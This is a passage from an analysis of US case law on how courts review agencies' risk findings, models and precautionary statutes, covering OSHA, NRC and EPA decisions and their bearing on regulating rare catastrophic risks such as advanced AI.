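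Marshall also thought the requirement would do harm in practice. The data on low doses of benzene were so poor that any dose-response curve would depend on arbitrary assumptions, and the industry witness had called his own estimate "slightly better than a guess". If courts insisted on a number, OSHA would have to leave workers exposed or present speculation as knowledge. Marshall took some comfort in the fact that a majority, Powell and the four dissenters, accepted that OSHA may regulate a risk that nobody can quantify.

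### Cotton dust, 428 chemicals and silica

Marshall predicted that the U.S. Supreme Court would eventually abandon the plurality's approach. Instead, a majority that included Marshall endorsed the significant-risk requirement a year later in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981).

The case concerned cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease called byssinosis. A Senate committee had reported that the disease affected up to 30 percent of workers in some rooms of some American mills, so the risk was plainly significant. The textile makers' lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that OSHA's limits were "extraordinarily severe and costly", and the companies argued that OSHA had to weigh those costs against the benefits. Five of the eight participating justices disagreed, reading "feasible" to mean "capable of being done", which ruled out a cost-benefit requirement.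 Powell, who had wanted such a requirement in Benzene, took no part. Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it can therefore require as much protection as an industry can technically and economically achieve.

OSHA reissued the 1 ppm benzene limit in 1987, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk. But regulating chemicals one at a time was slow. By 1988 the agency had issued only 24 standards for specific substances, and it expected that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades. In 1989 it tried to catch up by issuing a single rule for 428 substances, which tightened 212 existing limits, added 164 new ones and left 52 unchanged.

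Industry groups called the rule hasty, while the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, called it too weak. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down the entire rule in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992). The judges allowed OSHA to combine many substances in one rule but required it to support each limit with its own evidence. OSHA had estimated that the rule as a whole would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year, but it generally gave no estimates for individual substances. Its limit for bismuth telluride appeared to come from one study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. OSHA cited no study for its limit on vegetable oil mist.

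OSHA replied that scientists had no standard mathematical models for most harms other than cancer. The court pointed out that the agency had estimated the risks of lead and cotton dust, neither of which it had regulated as a carcinogen. The judges also objected that OSHA had set many limits well below the levels at which studies found harm, without explaining how it chose the margin. Other limits looked too lenient. OSHA estimated that at its new limit for vinyl bromide, 40 of every 1,000 workers would still die from a working lifetime of exposure, and its main excuse was a lack of time.

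The decision removed unchallenged limits along with the challenged ones. Seminario, a union official quoted in Multinational Monitor (1992), accepted much of the court's reasoning but called the outcome "extreme and unfortunate". OSHA went back to enforcing the older limits in March 1993, according to NOAA's *Introduction to Occupational Health*. Most of those came from a table that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968 (OSHRC, *Senco Products Inc*). Marshall's fear that workers would be harmed when evidence was missing looks reasonable here, although OSHA could have avoided some of the damage by explaining its choices.

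OSHA can satisfy the requirement with better evidence, even when the science is in dispute. In 2016 it cut the limit for silica, a mineral dust common in construction and foundries, to 50 micrograms per cubic meter, from 100 in general industry and 250 in construction. OSHA estimated that 45 years of exposure at 100 micrograms would kill 11 in 1,000 workers through silicosis alone, and that the new limit would lower this to 7. It expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths a year across several diseases.

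In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), the D.C. Circuit upheld OSHA's assumption that silica has no safe threshold, which industry had attacked much as it had in *Benzene*. OSHA had admitted "considerable uncertainty" about whether a threshold exists, but it had studies that found a lung cancer risk at 36 and even 10 micrograms, both below the new limit, so any threshold probably lay below that limit too. It had also explained that industry's contrary studies were a poor guide because they used particles that behave differently from silica. For benzene, by contrast, OSHA had assumed there was a risk at the existing limit.

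### A rare disaster

Benzene and silica harm some workers every year. The significant-risk requirement is harder to apply to a rare disaster, such as the kind a rule on advanced AI would aim to prevent, because whether the risk counts as significant depends on whether a court considers the risk to one person or the total number of deaths.

Suppose a technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people in a country of 330 million. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. But any one person's chance of dying is 100 in 330 million each year, or about 1 in 73,000 over 45 years, which is far below one in a thousand.

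Both of the plurality's reference points are odds for a single person, which helps challengers to the rule. The lower one may help them even more than it first appears, because it is the risk from a single drink of water. Someone who took five such drinks a day for 45 years would face a total risk of about 1 in 12,000. If all 330 million people did so, about 600 would die each year. The risk that Stevens called clearly insignificant would then be worse than the disaster on both measures.

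| Risk | One person's chance of death over 45 years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene, on the industry witness's upper estimate | 1 in 2,000 | 0.33 among 30,000 workers |
| Chlorinated water, at five drinks a day | 1 in 12,000 | 600 among 330 million people |
| The rare disaster | 1 in 73,000 | 100 among 330 million people |

The justices probably didn't do this multiplication, so the example is weak evidence of how they would have treated 600 deaths a year. Other parts of the opinion could help the agency. Stevens considered that OSHA might have thought saving two lives every six years was significant, and he objected only that the agency had not made that finding. As an example of how to judge a risk, he also cited an earlier rule on coke ovens, for which OSHA had calculated more than 200 excess deaths a year among 21,000 workers. In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit said that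 OSHA had met the requirement in the past with either the number of workers harmed or the risk to each worker.

But those totals came from fairly small workforces, so they also implied substantial risks for individuals. The coke-oven figure works out to about 1 in 100 per worker every year. Marshall addressed the problem more directly in a footnote, where he warned that if the law covered only risks that were large for each employee, OSHA could not regulate a substance that posed a small risk to any one worker but killed many in total. The plurality didn't respond, so its opinion leans toward individual risk without ruling out total deaths as a measure. An agency could reasonably argue that 100 expected deaths a year is significant as a matter of policy.

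The burden of proof could be a bigger obstacle. OSHA must show that a significant risk probably exists, though not that the harm will probably happen. Suppose experts give a 30 percent chance to a theory on which the disaster has a yearly probability of 1 in 3,000, and a 70 percent chance to a theory on which it is impossible. The average probability is still 1 in 10,000 and the expected toll is still 100 deaths a year. But there is probably no risk at all, so a literal reading of the plurality's test would defeat the rule.

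The agency could answer that the 1-in-10,000 figure already accounts for the experts' doubts and is itself the risk. The Benzene opinions don't settle whether that argument is sufficient. Only three justices joined the passage on the burden of proof, but the D.C. Circuit repeated it as the governing test in the silica case. An agency acting under a different statute might not face this burden, since the Court in Benzene interpreted only the workplace safety law.

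## Deference to predictions, models and default assumptions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, won in court with a forecast that reached much further into the future than any of OSHA's. In the 1970s it was licensing plants whose waste would stay dangerous for thousands of years, and the country had no permanent place for it. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision before making it, but not to choose the safest option. To avoid repeating the same argument about waste at every plant, the NRC put the environmental costs of reactor fuel into a single table for its licensing boards to use. In that table, it assumed that none of the most dangerous waste would ever escape once it was sealed in a permanent repository.

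### The zero-release assumption

The NRC admitted that this assumption might be wrong. In its final rule, from 1979, the commission took for granted that the government would bury the waste in a thick bed of salt. Water could get in, dissolve the radioactive material and carry it back to the surface. The commission thought this unlikely and called the evidence that the country would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable".

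Its staff had estimated that a meteor big enough to damage a repository would hit any given square kilometer once in 50 trillion years. At that rate, a repository covering 8 square kilometers would have about a 1 in 25 million chance of a hit over 250,000 years. They also estimated that a geologic fault would cut through one possible area in New Mexico once in 25 billion years. The chance that the government picks a bad site, or that people dig into a good one, is much harder to estimate. The staff accepted that nobody could rigorously verify the long-term risks.

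The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the rule, as did New York State. The D.C. Circuit struck it down in an opinion by Judge Bazelon, because the table kept the uncertainty about waste from affecting any decision to license a plant. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent in *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983).

Justice O'Connor gave three reasons for accepting the assumption. The NRC had made it for a limited purpose, the licensing of individual plants, and left the choice of a site and a disposal method to other proceedings. Zero was also just one figure in a table in which the NRC deliberately overstated other harms. The commission assumed, for example, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed, and O'Connor thought it could reasonably balance this pessimistic assumption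 against the optimistic one. Finally, the NRC was "making predictions, within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science". When a court reviews that kind of judgment, as opposed to a simple finding of fact, it "must generally be at its most deferential".

The opinion is best known for its phrase about the frontiers of science, but the NRC had other advantages. Its opponents did not dispute that a leak-free repository was more likely than not. NEPA also required the commission only to consider and disclose the risk, which it had done at length. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, had argued that the NRC should openly decide whether to license any reactors given the waste problem, and not hide its approval "behind a table of numbers". Even he thought it almost inconceivable that the table could change the outcome for a particular plant.

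O'Connor cited both Stevens's and Marshall's opinions in *Benzene* as support for deference, although OSHA lost that case. The Court in *Baltimore Gas* also ruled for an agency that had treated a danger as negligible. Deference of this kind can therefore protect a lax decision as well as a cautious one.

### Risks the NRC declined to study

Twenty years later the NRC declined to study a risk partly because it could not put a number on it. The owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California wanted to store spent fuel in casks on the site. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a local group asked the commission to examine the effects of a terrorist attack on the casks. The commission refused, saying that an attack was too remote from the act of licensing, that the risk was unquantifiable, that the group was in effect asking for a worst-case analysis (which NEPA no longer required),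 and that security secrets should not be handled in a public process.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four arguments in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006). The judges thought the NRC could study likely methods of attack, the site's weak points and the probable release of radiation without knowing how likely any particular attack was. They pointed out that the commission did this kind of work elsewhere. Since 1977 it had required plants to prepare for a defined hypothetical attack, and it was then carrying out a "top to bottom" review of security. In 1983 it had proposed using experts' subjective probabilities, or purely qualitative judgments, for hazards such as sabotage where data were scarce.

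The decision is narrow. The NRC had refused to consider terrorism at all, as a matter of law, so the judges reviewed that legal position rather than a scientific estimate and did not decide how serious the threat was. The group also challenged the commission's later supplemental assessment and lost, in the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, disagreed with the 2006 decision. It held that the NRC did not have to consider an airborne attack on the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey before renewing that plant's license, as Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) explains.

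Meanwhile, the repository assumed in *Baltimore Gas* was not built. In 1984 the NRC predicted that one would open by 2007–2009, and in 1990 it moved the date to 2025. The government then gave up on Yucca Mountain, its only prospective site. In 2010 the commission dropped the date and said a repository would be available "when necessary". It also found that spent fuel could safely stay at each plant for 60 years after the plant's license expired, up from 30.

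In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the D.C. Circuit quoted the "most deferential" standard from *Baltimore Gas* but still struck down both of the commission's findings. The NRC had "reasonable assurance" that a repository would open in time, but it had not studied what would happen if none did, and there was a real chance of that. It had also reasoned that leaks from the cooling pools would be harmless because past leaks had been. The court said that past leaks might have been harmless only because of local conditions or luck, and that the commission had to examine the extra 30 years of storage. The court gave little weight to the commission's promise of continued inspections, which it thought amounted to saying that leaks would not happen because the NRC was "on duty".

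The commission had done more work on fires in the pools, but it had estimated only how likely they were, not how much damage they would do. The court allowed an agency to skip estimating the damage only if the probability was effectively zero. Probability alone doesn't show whether a risk is small. If a fire has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $10 a year if the fire would cost $1 million, but $1 million a year if it would cost $100 billion.

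The NRC then wrote a full environmental impact statement, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). The statement still gave no numerical probability that the country would fail to build a repository. The court accepted a qualitative discussion instead, partly because the challengers had not suggested a better way to assess the chance and partly because the commission had this time considered the consequences of failure. The court also let the commission assume that people would guard and maintain the waste forever. The NRC conceded that a breakdown of those controls would be "catastrophic" but called it "remote", mainly because the storage sites are highly visible and the government was unlikely to abandon them. Those reasons are weak support for a forecast with no end date, and the court's acceptance of them suggests that an agency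 has wide latitude once it has addressed a question at all.

All these cases arose under NEPA, as *Seven County* did, so they too are weaker authority on rules that impose restrictions. After *Seven County*, a court might accept some of the gaps that led a court to reject the NRC's findings in 2012.

### From data to a prediction

Most forecasts about pollution and disease come from models. McGarity and Wagner, in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, reviewed 30 years of court challenges to the EPA's rules and described the agency's models as having two main parts. The first is data, such as a river's flow, temperature and nitrogen content. The second is a set of equations that use the data to predict, for example, how much algae will grow and whether the fish will die. Ideally the equations come from well-conducted studies, but such studies are scarce, so modelers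 often rely on untested theory or on a policy choice about how cautious to be.

The solvent agency's choice between a straight line and a threshold was a choice of equation, which can change the predicted risk. Suppose that rats breathing a chemical at 100 ppm develop 10 more cancers per 100 animals than unexposed rats do, and that people breathe it at 1 ppm, a level nobody has tested. A modeler who draws a straight line from zero through the rat result divides both the dose and the risk by 100, and predicts 1 extra cancer per 1,000 people at 1 ppm. A modeler who thinks the body repairs the damage below 10 ppm predicts none. In the table, the threshold model assumes that risk rises in a straight line from 10 ppm upward.

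| Dose | Extra cancers, straight line from zero | Extra cancers, threshold at 10 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ppm | 10 per 100 | 10 per 100 |
| 55 ppm | 5.5 per 100 | 5 per 100 |
| 10 ppm | 1 per 100 | None |
| 1 ppm | 1 per 1,000 | None |

The models make the same prediction at 100 ppm and nearly the same one at 55 ppm, so tests at those doses can hardly distinguish them. But if a million people breathe the chemical at 1 ppm, and people respond as rats do, the straight-line model predicts 1,000 cancers and the threshold model predicts none. Testing at 1 ppm isn't practical. If 5 percent of unexposed rats get the cancer, an experiment would need more than a million rats to have an 80 percent chance of detecting one extra case per 1,000.

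The EPA uses default assumptions where data are missing. For substances that cause cancer, its default is linear extrapolation, which assumes that risk at low doses is proportional to the dose. Under guidelines it proposed in 1996, the agency uses this assumption if the evidence supports it or if the evidence for a different relationship is too weak. A company that believes a chemical has a threshold, a dose below which it poses no risk, therefore needs good evidence for one. The default probably overstates the risk of some chemicals, and the EPA accepts that error to avoid missing real cancers.

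### A solid modeled as a gas

Courts ask whether a model has a rational relationship to what it represents, and whether the agency disclosed its assumptions and answered serious criticism. They don't require the model to be accurate in every detail. McGarity and Wagner concluded that judges know models simplify reality and will tolerate imperfect data if the agency explains itself. They also advised agencies not to use models that don't fit.

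The EPA ignored that principle with methylene diphenyl diisocyanate, or MDI, a chemical used to make foam and coatings. In the early 1990s the agency had to decide which of 189 air pollutants were "high risk", a label that gave companies less freedom to trade cuts in one pollutant against cuts in another. Studying each pollutant at each factory would have taken years, so the agency modeled a single hypothetical plant, meant to be typical, that released ten tons a year of an unspecified gas at 20°C from a chimney 10 meters high. The model predicted that people nearby would breathe about 5 micrograms per cubic meter, and the agency used that figure for all 189 substances.

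The EPA called a pollutant high risk if its predicted level was at least ten times the level the agency considered safe. The agency derived a safe level of 0.05 micrograms for MDI from a two-year study of rats. The predicted level was about 100 times higher, so the EPA listed MDI as high risk.

The chemical makers' trade association pointed out that MDI is a solid at 20°C. The EPA agreed, but said factories probably released it at higher temperatures, so it would spread like a gas. The agency cited no evidence for this, and the record showed that MDI is still a solid at 37°C. When the association added that MDI usually travels as fine particles that settle quickly, the agency answered that it "still believes" its model was appropriate.

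In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), the D.C. Circuit struck down the EPA's listing of MDI. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that an agency has broad discretion to simplify and needn't justify a general model again for every chemical, even if the fit is imperfect. He accepted the assumption of a single chimney because the association had no specific evidence that MDI was unusual in that respect. But he found no rational relationship between a model of a gas and MDI, which wasn't a gas. He compared the EPA to someone who assumes a fish comes from the sea, learns that it came from a lake, and still insists that it needs salt water.

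The opinion also gives agencies a reason to allow exceptions to their models. Ginsburg said that the more inflexibly an agency applies a model, the more closely a court will examine its response to specific evidence that the model fits poorly. The EPA had originally planned a "reality check", under which it would list a pollutant only if at least one factory reported emitting more than ten tons of it a year. It dropped this test out of a fair concern that small factories don't report their emissions, but it did not replace it. It then dismissed as irrelevant the association's data showing that no factory emitted that much MDI.

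The listing also failed because the EPA had never checked whether the harm it had used to set its safe level was the kind it meant to regulate. The agency had said it was looking for serious effects such as cancer, birth defects and death, but the rats in its only study had developed nasal lesions, which may have been reversible.

### Chloroform in drinking water

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to set a health goal for each contaminant at a level that causes no known or anticipated harm, with a margin of safety. The EPA set the goals for carcinogens at zero because its default assumption was that they have no safe dose. Industry groups objected, citing evidence that low doses seemed less dangerous than people generally believed. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *International Fabricare Inst. v. EPA* (1992), the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA had properly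 considered this evidence and let the zero goals stand.

Chloroform forms when water companies add chlorine to kill germs, and it causes tumors in rodents. In 1994 the EPA proposed a goal of zero chloroform in drinking water, in line with its default assumption. It then helped convene a panel of experts, who concluded that chloroform causes cancer by killing cells, which the body replaces by growing new ones rapidly. At low doses the cells survive, so this process doesn't start. With a chemical that damages DNA directly, however, even a small amount of damage might lead to a tumor.

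In March 1998 the EPA announced that it agreed chloroform had a threshold dose below which it would not cause cancer. It divided the dose that seemed safe in animals by a safety factor of 1,000 and calculated a drinking water goal of 600 parts per billion to prevent cancer. It proposed 300 parts per billion because chloroform can harm the liver at lower doses. In December it issued a final rule with a goal of zero, though it said the science behind the threshold was "well founded". The agency wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before departing from a long-held policy, but Congress's deadline arrived before it could do so.

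The chlorine industry sued and won in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). Congress had required the EPA to use "the best available, peer-reviewed science", and Judge Stephen Williams held that the agency could not set aside its own conclusion because later evidence might contradict it, since that is always possible. The EPA also said it was unsure how much of people's exposure came from water, a question whose answer could lower the goal to 70 parts per billion. Williams replied that this doubt might justify choosing 70, the bottom of the plausible range, but not a number outside the range.

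His reasoning leaves the default intact, since the industry did not challenge it. The EPA lost because it applied the default after finding enough evidence to abandon it under its own guidelines. If it had explained why the panel's evidence fell short, its position would have been much stronger and closer to the one it held in 1992. An agency might conclude that it is safer not to investigate its defaults too closely, which would be bad for public health and for industry.

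### Ozone and ethylene oxide

The EPA did better in two recent cases because it had checked its methods and answered its critics. In 2021 it revised limits on pollution that drifts across state lines and forms ozone. To predict ozone levels for that year, it would normally have run a photochemical model, which simulates how pollutants react in the air. It had already run one for other dates, so it estimated the 2021 levels by linear interpolation. If a monitor shows 78 parts per billion in one year and the model projects 71 seven years later, a straight line between them gives 73 five years after the first reading.

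In *Midwest Ozone Group v. EPA* (2023), the D.C. Circuit upheld an EPA rule challenged by an association that included several large power companies. Mitchell Williams' *Ozone Federal Appellate Court Addresses Challenge to Analytical Technique* recounts the association's argument that the EPA should have used what the association called "state of the science" modeling for 2021. The EPA had added one simple step to its usual modeling and checked the results with a second method, and the two agreed. Williams also notes that the agency was working under a tight legal deadline. Utility Dive reports that the association failed to show that using the full model would have led the EPA to regulate any state differently.

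Challengers who are right that a better method exists may still lose if they can't show that it would have changed the outcome. A year later, the EPA lost *Ohio v. EPA*, over a similar plan, but the quality of its ozone model did not decide that case either.

The dispute over ethylene oxide, a gas emitted by chemical plants, concerned a much larger scientific disagreement. In 2016 the EPA published a new estimate of the gas's cancer risk, which it relied on in a 2020 rule on emissions from chemical manufacturers. Texas's environmental agency had produced its own, lower estimate, and the industry wanted the EPA to use it. In December 2022 the EPA explained why it would not.

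Huntsman Petrochemical and two trade associations sued. According to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference to Agency* (2024), they made the procedural argument that the EPA should not have relied on a figure from its chemical database, because nobody had issued that figure as a regulation. The court in *Chemical Manufacturers* had largely resolved this point 30 years earlier, holding that the EPA need not take comments on the database itself, since people can object when the agency uses a figure from it in a rule. The challengers also argued that *Loper Bright* required the judges to evaluate the dispute for themselves.

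The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the EPA's use of the estimate. The court found that the agency had acted reasonably in preferring its estimate to the Texas one, not that the estimate was correct. E&E News' *DC Circuit rebuffs bid to block EPA chemical emissions crackdown* quotes Judge Bradley Garcia's conclusion that the agency had "addressed and rejected petitioners' arguments in detail".

The distinction became important when the agency's leadership changed. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026), the EPA now proposes to rescind its 2024 limits on ethylene oxide from sterilization plants and says it should not have relied on the 2016 estimate. Earthjustice objects in its *Comments on EPA's Proposal to Repeal Public Health Regulations for Ethylene Oxide* that the agency has not adequately explained its change of position and has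 ignored evidence that it and the D.C. Circuit had already addressed. If the EPA completes the repeal, its lawyers will presumably ask for the same deference they received in 2024. But under *Fox*, the agency will have to give a more detailed explanation because its new findings contradict its old ones.

In 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld the EPA's rejection of Texas's plan for controlling ozone pollution that drifts into other states. The Fifth Circuit (2026) withdrew that opinion in March and canceled the rejection, citing in part a notice the EPA published in January.

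### "Super deference"

Some lawyers call the attitude in *Baltimore Gas* "super deference", meaning that courts defer to agencies even more on science than on other matters. One good argument for this is that a judge who can't follow the chemistry is unlikely to improve on the agency's answer, as Bazelon warned. Another is that Congress knew the evidence would be incomplete. Davis, in *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law*, describes several environmental laws of the 1970s as authorizing agencies to act on findings at the frontiers of scientific inquiry. If judges insisted on settled science, they would take away much of the power those laws gave agencies.

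Critics reply that judgments of this kind also contain the policy choices that Winters found in risk assessment, such as which curve to use. A court that treats the whole decision as science defers to the agency's value judgments as much as to its scientific findings. The rule in *Baltimore Gas* also has the awkward effect that courts review an agency's decision least strictly when the agency knows least about the risk. An agency might gain deference by making its decision look more technical than it was.

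It is hard to tell how much the doctrine changes results. Judges may quote the "most deferential" line mainly when they have already decided to uphold a rule, and the D.C. Circuit quoted it in a 2012 decision that struck one down. The cases in this section can't settle the question because they were chosen to be instructive rather than typical. Estimates of how often agencies win need much larger samples.

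Courts seem to defer heavily to an agency's choice between plausible methods, and much less when the agency has ignored a question or an inconvenient fact. The NRC lost when it refused to consider terrorism, and again when it left out the consequences of having no repository. The EPA lost when it had no evidence that MDI behaves like a gas, and when it set a goal for chloroform that contradicted its own findings. The judges in these cases didn't replace the agency's method with a reasonable one it had rejected. The EPA won when it had to choose between two estimates of the danger of ethylene oxide. An agency forecasting a new danger would be wise to state its doubts openly and answer its critics in detail, even if it can't resolve the doubts.

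Two decisions fit this pattern less well. In *Gulf South Insulation* (1983), the Fifth Circuit closely examined the cancer estimate behind a ban on foam insulation and found too little data to support it. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association* (2023), the D.C. Circuit would not defer to a fisheries agency that had favored worst-case assumptions about whales, because the judges thought the statute did not allow this.

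## Statutes that tell agencies to act before harm is proved

The fisheries agency lost the whale case because of how Congress had worded the statute. Under different wording, the same caution might have been lawful or even required. Many American health and environmental laws are precautionary statutes, which direct an agency to act on possible harm or to leave a margin of safety. How much the agency has to prove can depend on a few words, which differ from statute to statute.

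| Wording | Where it appears | What the agency has to show |
|---|---|---|
| "has an adverse effect" | Clean Air Act of 1970, national air standards | Actual harm |
| "will endanger" | Clean Air Act of 1970, fuel additives | A significant risk of harm |
| "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | Clean Air Act since 1977 | A reasonable forecast of danger |
| "adequate margin of safety" | Clean Air Act, national air standards | That the limit allows for harms research has not yet identified |
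| "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" | Pesticide residues in food | Reliable data, if it wants to relax a tenfold safety factor for children |
| "not likely to jeopardize" | Endangered Species Act | Its best estimate, with no tilt toward caution |

Several statutes also require the "best available" science or data. The requirement isn't precautionary in itself. An agency can act on weak evidence if nothing better exists, but it can't set aside better evidence it already has, as the EPA did with chloroform.

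### Asbestos in Lake Superior

In *Reserve Mining*, the federal government, three states and several environmental groups sued a company directly rather than challenging a rule, and a trial judge heard the evidence. One of the laws they invoked covered water pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons", so the judges had to decide what "endangering" meant. The D.C. Circuit later relied on their interpretation.

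From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed the waste into Lake Superior, up to about 67,000 tons a day. In 1973 the plaintiffs argued that the waste contained fibers much like asbestos, which were getting into the town's air and Duluth's drinking water. Studies of asbestos workers had found three to four times the expected number of cancer deaths, but those workers had breathed far more dust than anyone in Silver Bay. Nobody knew how much the townspeople breathed, though their air held more fibers than St. Paul's. Asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop, and the plant was not yet 20 years old when the trial ended, so the lack of an outbreak was weak evidence of safety.

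The evidence on drinking water was weaker, because nobody had shown that swallowing asbestos causes cancer. The trial judge ordered a study of tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years, and the researchers found virtually no fibers. The plaintiffs' main medical witness had said beforehand that such a result would mean there was no danger so far, but afterward the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to settle anything. Another of their experts calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibers in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four. He had assumed twice the concentration that the trial judge found, so using the judge's figure would have lowered the estimate to about one-third.

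Arnold Brown, a doctor the court had appointed as a neutral expert, said that as a scientist he could not predict any extra cancers, but as a physician he thought a known human carcinogen should not be in people's water. The proof scientists want differs from the proof a court needs. Davis notes that many toxicologists accept a finding only if the probability that it arose by chance is at most 5 percent.

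Judge Bright (1975), in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the Eighth Circuit that harm was no more likely than not. The evidence supported only "a reasonable medical concern", but he held that this justified an order to end the pollution on reasonable terms. The trial judge had shut the plant immediately. Because the evidence was weak, the appeals court instead gave the company time to move its dumping to land, which the company estimated would cost about $243 million. It required the company to address its air pollution sooner, because the danger there looked greater. The plant produced 12 percent of the country's iron ore, according to Resources' *compromise on taconite*, and Resources' *last milepost in the taconite case* put the likely end of the dumping at 1980.

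### Lead in gasoline

The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), lead companies argued that this phrase required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for a 5–4 majority, answered that something can endanger people without harming them, as when a hurricane threatens a town but misses it. The part of the act on national air standards required an "adverse effect", and he inferred that Congress meant something less than actual harm when it chose "endanger". The House had also passed a version requiring "specific findings" from medical and scientific evidence, but Congress dropped that requirement from the final law.

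Wright held that danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so it has no fixed probability threshold, and people may be endangered by "a lesser risk of a greater harm". For example, an 80 percent chance of killing 125 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million both come to 100 expected deaths. If the statute had required probable harm, the EPA could have acted only against the first.

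Wright did not tell agencies to do this multiplication, and he limited the principle. In one footnote he cited a 1975 case in which the D.C. Circuit had let regulators disregard the worst type of reactor accident because it was so unlikely. In another he declined to say how remote a harm could be and still count as a danger. An agency therefore can't be sure that *Ethyl* covers a very improbable catastrophe.

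Wright's opinion is more helpful on harms that have never happened. The three-judge panel that first heard the case had written that the only convincing proof of potential harm is what has occurred in the past. Ethyl Corporation made a similar point about plagues and storms, which communities know from experience. Wright replied that a new kind of environmental change has no past disasters to learn from, and that this doesn't make it safe. He thought Congress had wanted to spare the public such disasters. Still, everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations. The dispute was over how much lead came from car exhaust and whether that amount mattered, which is a narrower uncertainty than whether a technology can cause a disaster at all.

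The companies also wanted the EPA to show that lead from gasoline was dangerous by itself. Wright gave the example of someone whose blood contains, per 100 grams, 30 micrograms of lead from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount alone would be a threat, but symptoms of poisoning can appear at 50 to 60. An agency may therefore count a hazard's contribution to a total that is already dangerous. It may also draw conclusions from suspected relationships, trends and theoretical projections, though not from "hunches or wild guesses".

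Judge Wilkey thought the EPA had been guessing. The agency argued, among other things, that lead from exhaust settles in dust, which small children then eat. He replied that most of this lead falls in busy streets, where toddlers don't play, and he quoted a memo in which EPA staff conceded that no study they cited directly implicated exhaust lead in harming anyone. He thought the EPA had to show at least that children probably swallowed the lead. The majority avoided deciding whether the dust theory was enough, because it thought the rest of the evidence could support the rule.

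*Ethyl* should remain good law despite the end of *Chevron* deference. Judge Wright concluded that the EPA's interpretation was correct, though he said he would have owed it considerable deference if he had doubted it. Congress also endorsed his approach in 1977, when it replaced both "will endanger" and "has an adverse effect" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger". That phrase was later at issue in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the greenhouse gas case.

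### How wide a margin of safety

An agency that decides to regulate must still set a numerical limit. For the most widespread air pollutants, the Clean Air Act requires a national standard that is "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety".

The EPA built such a margin into its 1978 standard for lead in the air. It wanted to keep nearly all young children below 30 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, and calculated that their average would have to be 15. It estimated that 12 of those 15 micrograms came from food and other sources that the standard would not affect, which left 3 for the air. Each microgram of lead per cubic meter of air added about 2 micrograms per deciliter to a child's blood, so the EPA set the limit at 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter.

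The lead industry objected that the EPA was guarding against effects that were not clearly harmful. Anemia in children began at about 40 micrograms, while researchers had found only changes in the chemistry of red blood cells at 15 to 20 micrograms. In *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA*, Judge Wright (1980) upheld the standard. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Lead Indus. Ass'n v. EPA* (1980), the court held that Congress had left both the threshold for an adverse effect and the margin of safety to the agency's discretion. It also held that the EPA did not have to consider whether industry could afford or achieve the standard.

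A margin of safety is harder to define when no level is known to be safe. A separate provision on hazardous air pollutants required "an ample margin of safety", but the EPA had no evidence of a harmless dose of vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make plastic. The NRDC argued that the provision required zero emissions, which would have closed much of the industry. The EPA had instead required emissions to be cut as far as the best available technology allowed.

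In 1987 the full D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in an opinion by Judge Robert Bork. Drawing on *Benzene*, he wrote that safe does not mean free of risk, so the EPA did not have to eliminate emissions. But the agency first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable based on health alone. It could consider cost and technology only afterward, when choosing how far below that level to go. Two years later the EPA adopted a rough benchmark for the first step, presuming that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person. It would then try to get as many people as possible below 1 in a million.

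The EPA may not consider cost in setting the national air standards, even at the second step. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, also read "requisite" to mean neither more nor less strict than necessary, and held that this gave the EPA enough guidance to satisfy the Constitution. The Court then sent the case back for review of the standards themselves, which covered ozone and fine particles.

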